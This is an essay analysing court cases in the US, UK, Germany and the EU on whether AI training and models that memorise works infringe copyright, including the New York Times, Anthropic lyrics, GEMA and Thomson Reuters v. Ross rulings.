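1. Is the trained model itself a copy of the song? If so, whoever stores the weights is storing the song, and whoever shares them is distributing it, even if no user ever asks for the lyrics.
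2. Does the chatbot's answer infringe copyright? If it does, a court may also have to decide whether the developer made that copy or the user who typed the request.
3. Does the memorisation defeat a fair use defence for the training that would otherwise succeed?

A developer can lose on one of these and win on another. Fair use is also an American defence, so German judges ask instead whether a specific exception in their copyright law covers the copying.

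### Early attacks on the models themselves

Authors first challenged the models as derivative works. In their 2023 complaint against Meta, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden argued that each Llama model was an unauthorised adaptation of their books because it could not work without expression taken from them. Judge Chhabria dismissed the claim in November 2023, calling it "nonsensical". He saw no way to understand Llama as "a recasting or adaptation of any of the plaintiffs' books".

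Chhabria's ruling on Meta's motion to dismiss did not decide whether a model can be a copy. The authors had relied on the right to prepare derivative works, and they had not alleged that Llama could output a page of any text. A file that holds a chapter of *The Bedwetter* unchanged reproduces part of the book without adapting it. The claim about copying books for training went ahead because Meta had not asked Chhabria to dismiss it.

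Another judge in the same district was more receptive in August 2024. Sarah Andersen and other artists had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. They quoted the company's chief executive as saying that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Judge William Orrick let the artists pursue the theory that the model contained their works in some form, and that companies distributing the model were therefore distributing the works.

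The chief executive's claim cannot be literally true, because it implies compression of 50,000 to one, and ordinary image formats shrink a photograph by a factor of perhaps ten or twenty. A two-gigabyte file can hold only a tiny part of such a collection, so an artist has to show that her pictures are in that part. Orrick did not require this when he considered whether to dismiss the complaint, because at that stage a judge assumes that its factual allegations are true.

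### The articles that GPT-4 recited

*The New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and filed 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of a *Times* article, had continued it nearly word for word. One of the articles it quoted came from a 2019 investigation into predatory lending to New York taxi drivers. The complaint also described an exchange in which a user told ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking "Snow Fall", a feature about an avalanche, and asked for the first paragraph. ChatGPT provided that paragraph and then more of the article.

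OpenAI answered in early 2024 that the repetition was a rare bug, and that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results and had fed the model long extracts from the articles. This argument has some force for outputs, because people don't read the news by prompting a model with half an article. It does much less to show that the model does not contain the articles, since the prompts did not include the words that came next and GPT-4 must have contained them.

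In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal district court in Manhattan, let most of the newspapers' copyright claims proceed. The main dispute about outputs concerned contributory infringement, which is liability for helping someone else infringe. Under this theory, a user who prompts ChatGPT for an article makes the infringing copy, and OpenAI and Microsoft are liable for assisting. The companies said they had not known of any particular user who did this. Stein held that the newspapers had plausibly alleged that users were obtaining infringing text and that the companies knew or had reason to know it, relying on the examples and the publicity about such copying. He also declined to dismiss claims about copying more than three years before the suit, because OpenAI had not shown that the newspapers should have discovered it sooner.

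The ruling established only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Evidence has since emerged for both sides, including OpenAI's figure of 24 word-for-word repeats in 20 million conversations. Stein has not yet ruled on fair use.

Stein made a second ruling on outputs in October 2025, in the suit by book authors. They had asked ChatGPT for a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and for ideas for a sequel. He held that a jury could find the results similar enough to the novel to infringe, because they reproduced its plot, characters and setting in different words. An output can therefore infringe even if the model has not memorised any of the book's sentences, and a filter that looks for matching text will not catch it.

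### Song lyrics and Claude

The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO complained about Claude's answers, which the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not done. Their 2023 complaint covers lyrics from more than 500 songs by artists including Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. It included examples of lyrics that Claude had reproduced when prompted. In one, the publishers asked only for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, and Claude produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie".

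Lyrics suit this kind of claim better than novels. They are short, and hundreds of websites repeat them, so models tend to memorise them. A user who wants the words of a song gets all of them from a single answer. Websites also pay publishers to display lyrics, so publishers can point to an existing market that the chatbot may be displacing.

The two sides settled part of the dispute in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against Claude reciting the lyrics and apply them to future models. If the publishers reported a failure, Anthropic would investigate and respond. Judge Eumi Lee approved the settlement. The agreement does not restrict training on lyrics, as TBPN Digest's *Anthropic wins court ruling blocking record labels' injunction* (2025) noted.

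The publishers also wanted an injunction to keep their lyrics out of Claude's training data during the case. Lee refused it in March 2025. The publishers had argued that Anthropic was damaging their market for licences, and she answered that this market could not yet be defined because "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025, for Reuters). Her opinion did not address whether the training was fair use.

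That month she also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, but let the publishers amend them. She let the amended claims proceed in October 2025. By then the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to produce lyrics, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025). They also alleged that Anthropic profited from this, earning money when a user requests lyrics and again when Claude generates them, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025).

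Anthropic and the music publishers suing it both asked for summary judgment in 2026. Anthropic argued that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are the ones who cause Claude to output lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also said that it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers responded in August that a copier that does not need a work has no justification for taking it. They also argued that Claude's recitation of the lyrics shows why Anthropic copied them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

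Alsup had faced the same difficulty with books and excused it, because a developer needs so many books that any one is as reasonable a choice as another. That reasoning is harder to apply to lyrics, since Alsup relied heavily on the fact that none of the copied text had reached the public, and the publishers have examples of lyrics that did.

Lee held a day-long hearing on October 21, 2026. She seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and said that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in the case, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because a court could rule differently on a full recital of "American Pie", a new song containing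 two of its lines and a birthday poem that borrows nothing. She had not ruled on the motions by the end of October.

On November 4 a California federal judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. The publishers may amend and refile those claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

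### Why memorisation did not decide Bartz or Kadrey

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could assume that Anthropic's models had stored the authors' books almost word for word because he was deciding only whether training was fair use. He counted the text inside the model as the last of four copies made for training, and found that the same purpose justified all four. If training "reasonably required making copies within the LLM or otherwise", he held, those copies were part of a transformative use.

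In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup could treat training as fair use despite memorisation because Claude's filters kept the memorised text from users, much as Google had shown only snippets of the books it scanned. By that comparison, a developer may keep a whole book in its model as long as the public cannot read it.

The word "if" in Alsup's sentence is important. If memorising text is a fault, as Anthropic had told him, training did not require the stored copies, and a model that had memorised less would have served the purpose better. Anthropic's best answer is that some memorisation is unavoidable when training at this scale, but Alsup made no finding on that. He assumed without deciding that a model is a copy of what it has memorised, so rights-holders can't cite *Bartz* as authority for that proposition.

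In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria concluded that Llama could not replace the plaintiffs' books in the market because it had been found to reproduce only short fragments of them. He did not have to consider whether Llama's weights contained the books, since fragments of that size would not reduce an author's sales.

The two developers won for different reasons. Anthropic relied on filters around a model that might have memorised whole books. Because Meta lets anyone download Llama, it could not rely on filters and needed to show that the model itself could reproduce very little memorised text.

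Researchers later extracted most of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, a plaintiff in *Kadrey*, from Llama 3.1 70B. This finding would probably not have changed the ruling on market harm, because their method works only for someone who already has the book. It would have mattered much more if the court had been asked whether Llama contained a copy of the book.

### London and Munich, November 2025

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on whether a trained model contains copies of works it was trained on. The High Court in London ruled on November 4 in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and a regional court in Munich ruled on November 11 in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Much of the difference comes from what the plaintiffs had to prove and what evidence they offered.

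Getty began with a broad case about the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial it dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that any of it had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim over the model's output after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the disputed images. That left a claim of secondary infringement. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company infringes if it imports or deals in an "article" that it has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the trained model was such an article, but the court rejected the claim, as the law firm Herzog (2025) reported.

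Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be an intangible thing, such as a file, but held that an infringing copy must be a copy and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored one. Getty had argued that a model counts as an infringing copy if somebody copied photographs to make it, even if the model contains none of them. Because Getty did not claim that the weights contained or stored copies, the judge had no occasion to weigh evidence that the model had memorised a particular Getty photograph.

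GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on them, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. When GEMA used simple prompts to ask for the lyrics, ChatGPT gave them back nearly verbatim. It had no internet access at the time, which showed that the lyrics came from the model, according to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*.

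The Munich court found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in GPT-4 and GPT-4o themselves and in the chatbot's answers, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act implements an EU directive that covers copying "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The judges held that a work does not need to be directly perceptible to a person, as long as someone can make it perceptible with technical help. It made no difference that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over the models' weights.

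| | *Getty*, London | *GEMA*, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs |
| Model | Stable Diffusion | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| What the plaintiff had to prove | Stability imported or dealt in an "infringing copy" | OpenAI reproduced the lyrics in some form |
| Evidence that the model held the works | None; Getty did not argue that it did | ChatGPT recited the lyrics without internet access |
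| Is the model a copy? | No | Yes, of those lyrics |

OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, the closest EU equivalent to a fair use defence for training. It lets anyone copy works that they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically for patterns and trends, unless the owner has reserved the right. The Munich court accepted that the exception could cover copies made to assemble and analyse a dataset. But it held that a model that retains a whole lyric goes beyond extracting information from it, so the exception did not cover the copies in the weights. The court also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the lyrics in the answers, because GEMA's requests were so simple.

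The London and Munich judgments conflict less than the law firm Osler suggested in *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, where it concluded that an international consensus is probably years away. A London judge might well find that a model contained a song if the model reproduced all of it, and a Munich judge would have no reason to call a model a copy if it reproduced nothing. The real disagreement is about trained models that developers import from abroad. Under *Getty*, copying abroad does not make a model an infringing copy if it retains none of the works.

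In December 2025, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on secondary infringement. The law firm Hannes Snellman expected OpenAI to appeal in the Munich case.

### Melodies, chance and the Suno ruling

GEMA won again in Munich on July 31, 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno had infringed the six sample compositions in four ways: by copying them for training in the United States, by copying them in Germany through memorisation in the model, by offering that model to the public, and through its outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also discards some detail but still contains the work. Suno has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

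Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. The judges agreed that a plaintiff could undermine its own evidence by steering the model, which they defined as using suggestive prompts to push it towards a particular result. They held that repeating an identical prompt was not steering, because the input and the model's probabilities stay the same each time. After ruling out steering and chance, they accepted a single matching output per work as proof. They also refused to commission an expert opinion because Suno had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation, according to Conventus Law.

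This is good evidence that the model contains the melody but much weaker evidence of harm, because hardly any listener will ever hear the model produce a melody that turns up once in 50,000 identical requests.

The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. It applied American law, spent about 30 pages on fair use and decided against the company, which had got round YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. The ruling does not bind any American court. But under its approach, a company cannot avoid a training claim by having trained its model abroad. Location helped Stability in London, where the training claim collapsed because nobody could show that the training had taken place in Britain.

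### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has its first case about generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over answers given by the Gemini chatbot, and a court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about what the chatbot tells its users. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026, and the judges will rule later.

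One of Like Company's websites had reported that a Hungarian singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, its summary described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and the objections of critics. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that neither the pool nor the objections were in the article. Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the article.

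Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of a publication. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In the same advisory part, he discussed whether a trained model could be a copy. He warned that some of his views there were provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

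He gave firmer advice about answers that a chatbot writes after fetching an article from the web. In his view, publishers have no monopoly on facts, but a chatbot's use of an article can infringe copyright if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is responsible when such uses are inherent in its business model, or when it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

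Reuters called the opinion a setback in *Setback for Google* (2026), but it could help the company as much as it hurts. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet Szpunar's test, which is unsurprising because most of the summary was invented. Szpunar's advice on training would also help every developer in the EU if the judges adopted it. Adopting it would not necessarily overturn *GEMA*, because the Munich court had also accepted the exception for analysing text and objected only to what the model retained.

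### Does a model contain what people can extract from it?

*The Files are in the Computer*, a 2024 paper by Cooper and Grimmelmann, makes the best-known argument that a model's weights can be a copy of a work the model has memorised. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which it can be perceived, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A DVD is a copy of a film even though nobody can watch it without a player. By this argument, a weights file is also a copy if a computer can use it to reproduce a chapter of a novel almost exactly, however the file stores the chapter.

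On this account, the model memorises the chapter during training, and the output only reveals it. This answers the objection that a plaintiff used strange prompts, since no prompt can retrieve text the model does not contain. It also distinguishes a language model from a video recorder, which contains no films until its owner records one. The argument applies only to works the model has memorised, so a model can be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

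Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a commentary on *GEMA*, argues that the copying happens when a developer collects the data, and that treating the trained model as a reproduction is technically and doctrinally misguided. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* describes how rights-holders have retreated from claiming that models are databases full of copies to claiming that they behave like storage because they sometimes memorise. That history may be accurate, but the narrower claim is much easier to prove.

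A better reply is to accept that models memorise and dispute how much that matters. The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes that a copy exists only when someone can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. Without some such limit, the definition of a copy could become very broad. The digits of pi probably contain every novel ever written, but no one would call pi a copy, because the directions for finding a novel in it would be about as long as the novel. A passage that a model produces only after a hundred thousand attempts is closer to that case than is a song it reproduces on request.

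Under the "normal use" proposal, the same weights could hold no copy behind a filtered chatbot but hold one once somebody downloads them, because the test depends on the product rather than the file. Copyright law does not usually work that way, since an encrypted e-book is a copy even for someone without the key. The proposal also would not have protected OpenAI in Munich, where the prompts were ordinary requests for song lyrics.

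Lemley and Cooper expect a test under current American law that counts only works that are straightforward to extract. This seems the most workable answer, though judges would have to decide how much difficulty is too much. The test also wouldn't settle the question for language models in general, because the result would vary by book and by model.

### Open-weight models and orders to destroy

In the United States, the dispute over whether a model's weights are a copy of the text it memorised may matter little for a company that keeps its weights private. Fair use could excuse the copy inside the model, as it did in *Bartz*, and a filter could keep the text from users. A company that publishes its weights has neither protection. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *Harry Potter*, Meta distributes the novel every time someone downloads the model, and the downloader makes another copy. A court would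 judge that distribution separately from the training, and Alsup's main reason for excusing the stored text in *Bartz*, that none of it reached the public, would not apply.

Statutory damages are awarded per work, so the cost would depend on how many works a model has memorised, not on how many people downloaded it. Models memorise famous books most thoroughly, and the owners of those books are the most likely to have registered them and to be able to afford a lawsuit. Each business that hosted the model could face its own claim. A developer could reduce the risk by testing for memorised books before release and retraining if it found any, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already saved.

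If a model is not a copy, publishing its weights does not infringe reproduction or distribution rights, so a publisher has to pursue the people who extract text or show that the developer helped them. National differences also matter. Under *Getty*, a developer can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain if the weights store none of the works. Under *GEMA*, offering a model in Germany is risky if it has memorised German songs, wherever it was trained.

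The *Times* asked the court in New York to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates its articles. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of items used to make infringing copies, as well as the copies themselves. A model that is not itself a copy might therefore be at risk if a court found that people had used it to produce infringing text.

A judge does not have to make such an order, and it would be hard to justify if the infringing text were a tiny share of what the model learned. The alternatives are damages, a filter like the one Anthropic agreed to maintain for lyrics, or retraining without the works in question. The Munich court's order against OpenAI shows why the model's legal status affects that choice. The order covered the lyrics stored in the models as well as those in ChatGPT's answers, and a filter can stop a chatbot from reciting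 lyrics but does not remove them from the weights.

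## The first appeal ruling and the pending New York case, 2026

The first US appeal court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, did not make fair use of the case summaries it copied to train a search tool, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross's tool did not generate text, so the ruling does not decide whether a company may train a chatbot on books and newspapers. That question is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, where OpenAI and Microsoft have asked him to rule in their favour without a trial.

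### How headnotes trained a search tool

Nobody owns the text of US court opinions, but Thomson Reuters makes money by organising them in its database, Westlaw. Westlaw places short summaries called headnotes above each opinion. Each headnote covers one point of law and links to the passage it came from. Westlaw also indexes these points by legal topic in its Key Number System.

Ross began when three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered a competition to solve a problem with IBM's Watson computer. They wanted to let lawyers ask legal questions in plain language instead of searching by keyword. Ross tried to license Westlaw's content for training, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). So Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write training material.

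LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, described how Ross used them:

1. A drafter turned a Westlaw headnote into a question. To take an invented example, the headnote "A landlord must warn tenants about a stair he knows to be broken" might become "Must a landlord warn tenants about a stair he knows to be broken?"
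2. The drafter added four to six passages from court opinions and graded each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
3. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable form and trained its program to recognise which passages answered which questions.
4. When a lawyer asked a question, the finished program searched about ten million opinions and returned the passages that fitted best.

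Unlike a language model, Ross's program learned only to match questions with existing passages, so its users never saw a headnote or any new text. But Ross had benefited from the editors' work, because the memos used the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage supported which point.

Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), Ross shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

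### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Judge Stephanos Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit, but he heard this case as a trial judge in Delaware, so the appeal went to his colleagues.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (2023), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Thomson Reuters argued that the memo questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end. Ross admitted that the headnotes had influenced the questions but said that lawyers had drafted them. Thomson Reuters claimed that all 25,000 questions were copies but asked for judgment on only 2,830, the ones where it said Ross's own expert had admitted copying. Bibas denied most of what both sides asked for and left fair use to a jury.

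He later postponed the trial and invited the parties to argue the points again. On February 11, 2025, he changed his mind and ruled mostly for Thomson Reuters, as the ABA Journal reported. "Wisdom does not always find me," he wrote. He compared the 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions, and concluded that any reasonable juror would have to find that Ross had copied 2,243 of them. He said he could judge the similarity himself because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes", a remark quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*.

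Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that Bibas decided the first and fourth fair use factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross. He found that Ross's purpose was no different from Westlaw's, since Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool. The software cases did not help Ross, because Accolade and Connectix had needed to copy code to learn how a console worked. On the fourth factor, he found harm both to Westlaw's research business and to a potential market for headnotes as training data. Skadden explains that Ross lost that point partly because it had not offered enough evidence to rule out the harm.

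Bibas noted that he was considering only AI that does not generate text. The law professor Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that Bibas had not explained why that mattered and had ignored the closest precedents, in which courts approved a plagiarism detector that stored students' essays and the book searches in *HathiTrust* and *Google Books*. In each case the copier analysed whole texts and showed users something else, as Ross did. The criticism is fair, but Ross, unlike those copiers, was trying to replace the works it copied.

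Bibas then allowed an appeal before any trial on the remaining issues. He asked the Third Circuit whether the headnotes and the Key Number System were original enough for copyright, and whether Ross's copying was fair use.

### The argument in June 2026

Ross's lawyer opened the June 11 hearing by relying on a decision the same court had issued two months earlier, according to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript. In that case ASTM, which writes technical standards, had tried to stop UpCodes from posting standards that building laws had adopted. The judges sided with UpCodes even though it had copied the standards word for word, because its purpose was to tell people "only what the law is", as quoted in Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross could argue that its tool also told people what the law was.

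But UpCodes was a risky precedent for Ross. Sterne Kessler points out that ASTM lost because it failed to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market, whereas Thomson Reuters had concrete evidence of harm. Thomson Reuters argued that customers could use Ross instead of Westlaw, that it had lost its exclusive use of headnotes to train its own AI tools, and that it had lost possible licence fees for training data. The judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability, in Ross appeal*).

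The narrow ruling was close to what Thomson Reuters, the winning side, had requested. "This is not a generative AI case," its lawyers wrote in a brief quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. They accepted that copying to train AI might be fair use in other circumstances, but argued that it was not when the copier was building a commercial substitute for the original.

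### Whether a headnote is original

Ross described a headnote as a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's holding and asked the Third Circuit whether anyone could own one, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The three judges held that Thomson Reuters could own these headnotes. They reasoned that copyright requires only a minimal "creative spark", which the editors supplied by choosing which point to summarise, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to put them briefly and accurately. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes this part of the ruling.

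The judges did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's sentence word for word could qualify, because none of the 2,243 did. Bibas had kept only headnotes whose wording was close to the memo question and far from the opinion, so they all contained a good deal of the editors' own language. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's wording, so the ruling may not protect many of its other headnotes, which number about 28 million. The judges also did not rule on the Key Number System, because Ross had not challenged the system's originality in its briefs.

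Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance criticised the decision three days later in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing in the subtitle that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Under the merger rule, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody can own any of them, since owning the words would mean owning the idea. A legal rule can be stated accurately in a sentence or two in only a few ways, especially by editors who must stay close to the judge's language. If Thomson Reuters owns one of them, it comes uncomfortably close to owning a statement of the law.

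The objection has some force for a bare rule such as "a contract requires consideration". It is weaker for headnotes that combine a rule with selected facts, because two editors would probably choose different facts. The memo drafters could also have read the opinions and written their own questions. One drafter weakened Ross's position on this point by calling the headnotes "an easy way" to frame questions, which suggests that other ways existed.

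### The four factors on appeal

The Third Circuit agreed with Bibas on the result but not on every factor. It also came out the opposite way from Judge Alsup, on all four, when he considered Anthropic's training copies in *Bartz*:

| Factor | Bibas on Ross, 2025 | Third Circuit on Ross, 2026 | Alsup on Anthropic's training, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character | Against the developer | Against | For |
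| 2. Nature of the work | For | Slightly for | Against |
| 3. Amount used | For | Against | For |
| 4. Effect on the market | Against | Against | For |

On the first factor, Montgomery-Reeves called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross had used them only in training. She accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but Ross had trained the program for its research platform, and both companies ultimately used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law.

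According to Brinsa, the judges distinguished Ross's case from the precedents it cited. Google's search tool served a different purpose from the books and might lead readers to buy them, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. The copiers in the software cases had needed to copy. Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions but used headnotes because that was faster, and the judges wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

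The judges also described Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw in a footnote. Ross had tried to use a law-firm investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee had asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer, and another had used a student account while hiding who employed him. They said that if good faith still matters to fair use, it counted against Ross.

The second factor leaned slightly towards Ross because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third, Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, which would be about 22,000, roughly ten times the number covered by the ruling. The small share did not persuade the judges, because each headnote was a complete work and Ross had needed none of them. Bibas had decided this factor for Ross because no headnote reached its users, the test Judge Leval had used in *Google Books*.

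The judges also decided the fourth factor against Ross, whose product was meant to replace Westlaw. Ross argued that its tool would improve access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI, but its defence still failed.

### Did the court rely on a licensing market?

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) went further, reporting that training on copyrighted material is not fair use when a licensing market for it exists or is emerging. Mills quoted the judges as finding that the market for headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing". According to Mills, they noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on headnotes, and said that the lack of licences to other companies did not prove there was no market.

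Mills may be unreliable here, because Mills also states that the Third Circuit affirmed the fair use ruling in *Bartz*, which no appeal court reviewed. Brinsa's factor-by-factor account of the opinion bases the fourth factor on substitution and does not mention a licensing market. But the quotation fits Thomson Reuters's argument on appeal and Bibas's 2025 finding, so the judges probably did count lost licence fees as an additional harm.

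Even so, the ruling does not establish that a licensing market defeats fair use. The three appeal judges had already found that Ross's use was barely transformative and that its product was a direct substitute for Westlaw. Alsup and Chhabria, who refused to count lost licence fees, thought that training a language model was highly transformative. A judge can follow both approaches by counting the fees only when the use is not transformative. The appeal judges did not have to decide whether a developer with a much stronger claim on the first factor would lose because publishers had begun to sell licences.

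### What the ruling changes for *Bartz*

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's AI was "not a generative AI", meaning that it would not create new expression, and she called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Fifteen months earlier, Alsup had declined to follow Bibas's ruling because Ross's AI was not generative. His main ground for the training decision, that Claude produces new text, therefore still stands. The Third Circuit did not consider bulk scanning of purchased books or a stored library of pirated ones, so *Ross* has no direct bearing on Alsup's rulings on either practice.

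Lawyers expected other courts to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance thought generative AI companies should be worried, and two parts of the opinion support his view.

The first is how the judges described the purpose of training. At least in the Third Circuit, a developer can no longer expect to win by saying that it only analysed the works and never showed them to anyone. That was true of Ross, which still lost because the judges looked at what its trained program was for. Alsup and Chhabria also looked at the finished product, so they would not necessarily disagree with the method. They found a new purpose because a chatbot can do many things that a novel cannot. But a chatbot trained on Westlaw's headnotes and sold to lawyers as a research assistant would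 have a purpose very close to Westlaw's, even though it would write new sentences.

The judges' remark about ease and necessity is a bigger problem for *Bartz*. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have done without the authors' books at greater expense, but still found the copying reasonably necessary. Under the Third Circuit's standard, saving time and money does not excuse copying. Anthropic's best reply would be that the judges applied this standard to a use with almost no transformative purpose, and that a transformative use needs less justification. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the third factor depend almost entirely on the first.

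*Ross* binds trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not in California or New York. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, and a copyright owner can generally sue a company in the state where it is incorporated. An owner whose work competes closely with a chatbot now has a reason to sue in Delaware, though the company could ask to move the case.

The Third Circuit reviewed a partial judgment. The rest of the case, including damages and the thousands of memos outside the 2,243, is still before the trial court.

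### The motions in New York

Stein manages *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft together with suits by other newspapers and by book authors. A panel of federal judges sent him the book authors' California cases against OpenAI in April 2025. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

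At the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, statutory damages on 10.8 million works would be $8.1 billion. The actual total is likely to be lower, since owners usually qualify for statutory damages only if they registered their works in time. The law also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so OpenAI can argue that a day's newspaper is a single work. Publishers can answer that they put each article online separately. That dispute could change the total by a factor of a hundred or more.

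Microsoft and OpenAI have both asked for summary judgment on fair use. Microsoft argued that fair use covers training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news articles, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. OpenAI relies partly on its finding that ChatGPT hardly ever repeats the plaintiffs' articles to ordinary users. The news organisations replied that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

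Stein has to resolve factual doubts against the companies because they asked for judgment. If the plaintiffs can show a genuine dispute about lost readers or lost licence fees, he may send the fourth factor to a jury. In *Kadrey*, the authors offered no evidence of market dilution that would have allowed a jury to decide that factor. The New York plaintiffs have had much longer to collect such evidence and can study records of how people use ChatGPT.

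Stein may also treat the uses separately, as Alsup did, and could reach different results for training on news, training on books, obtaining books from shadow libraries and repeating articles in answers. Rijo reports that OpenAI's account of the litigation lists two 2026 orders in which Stein narrowed the claims.

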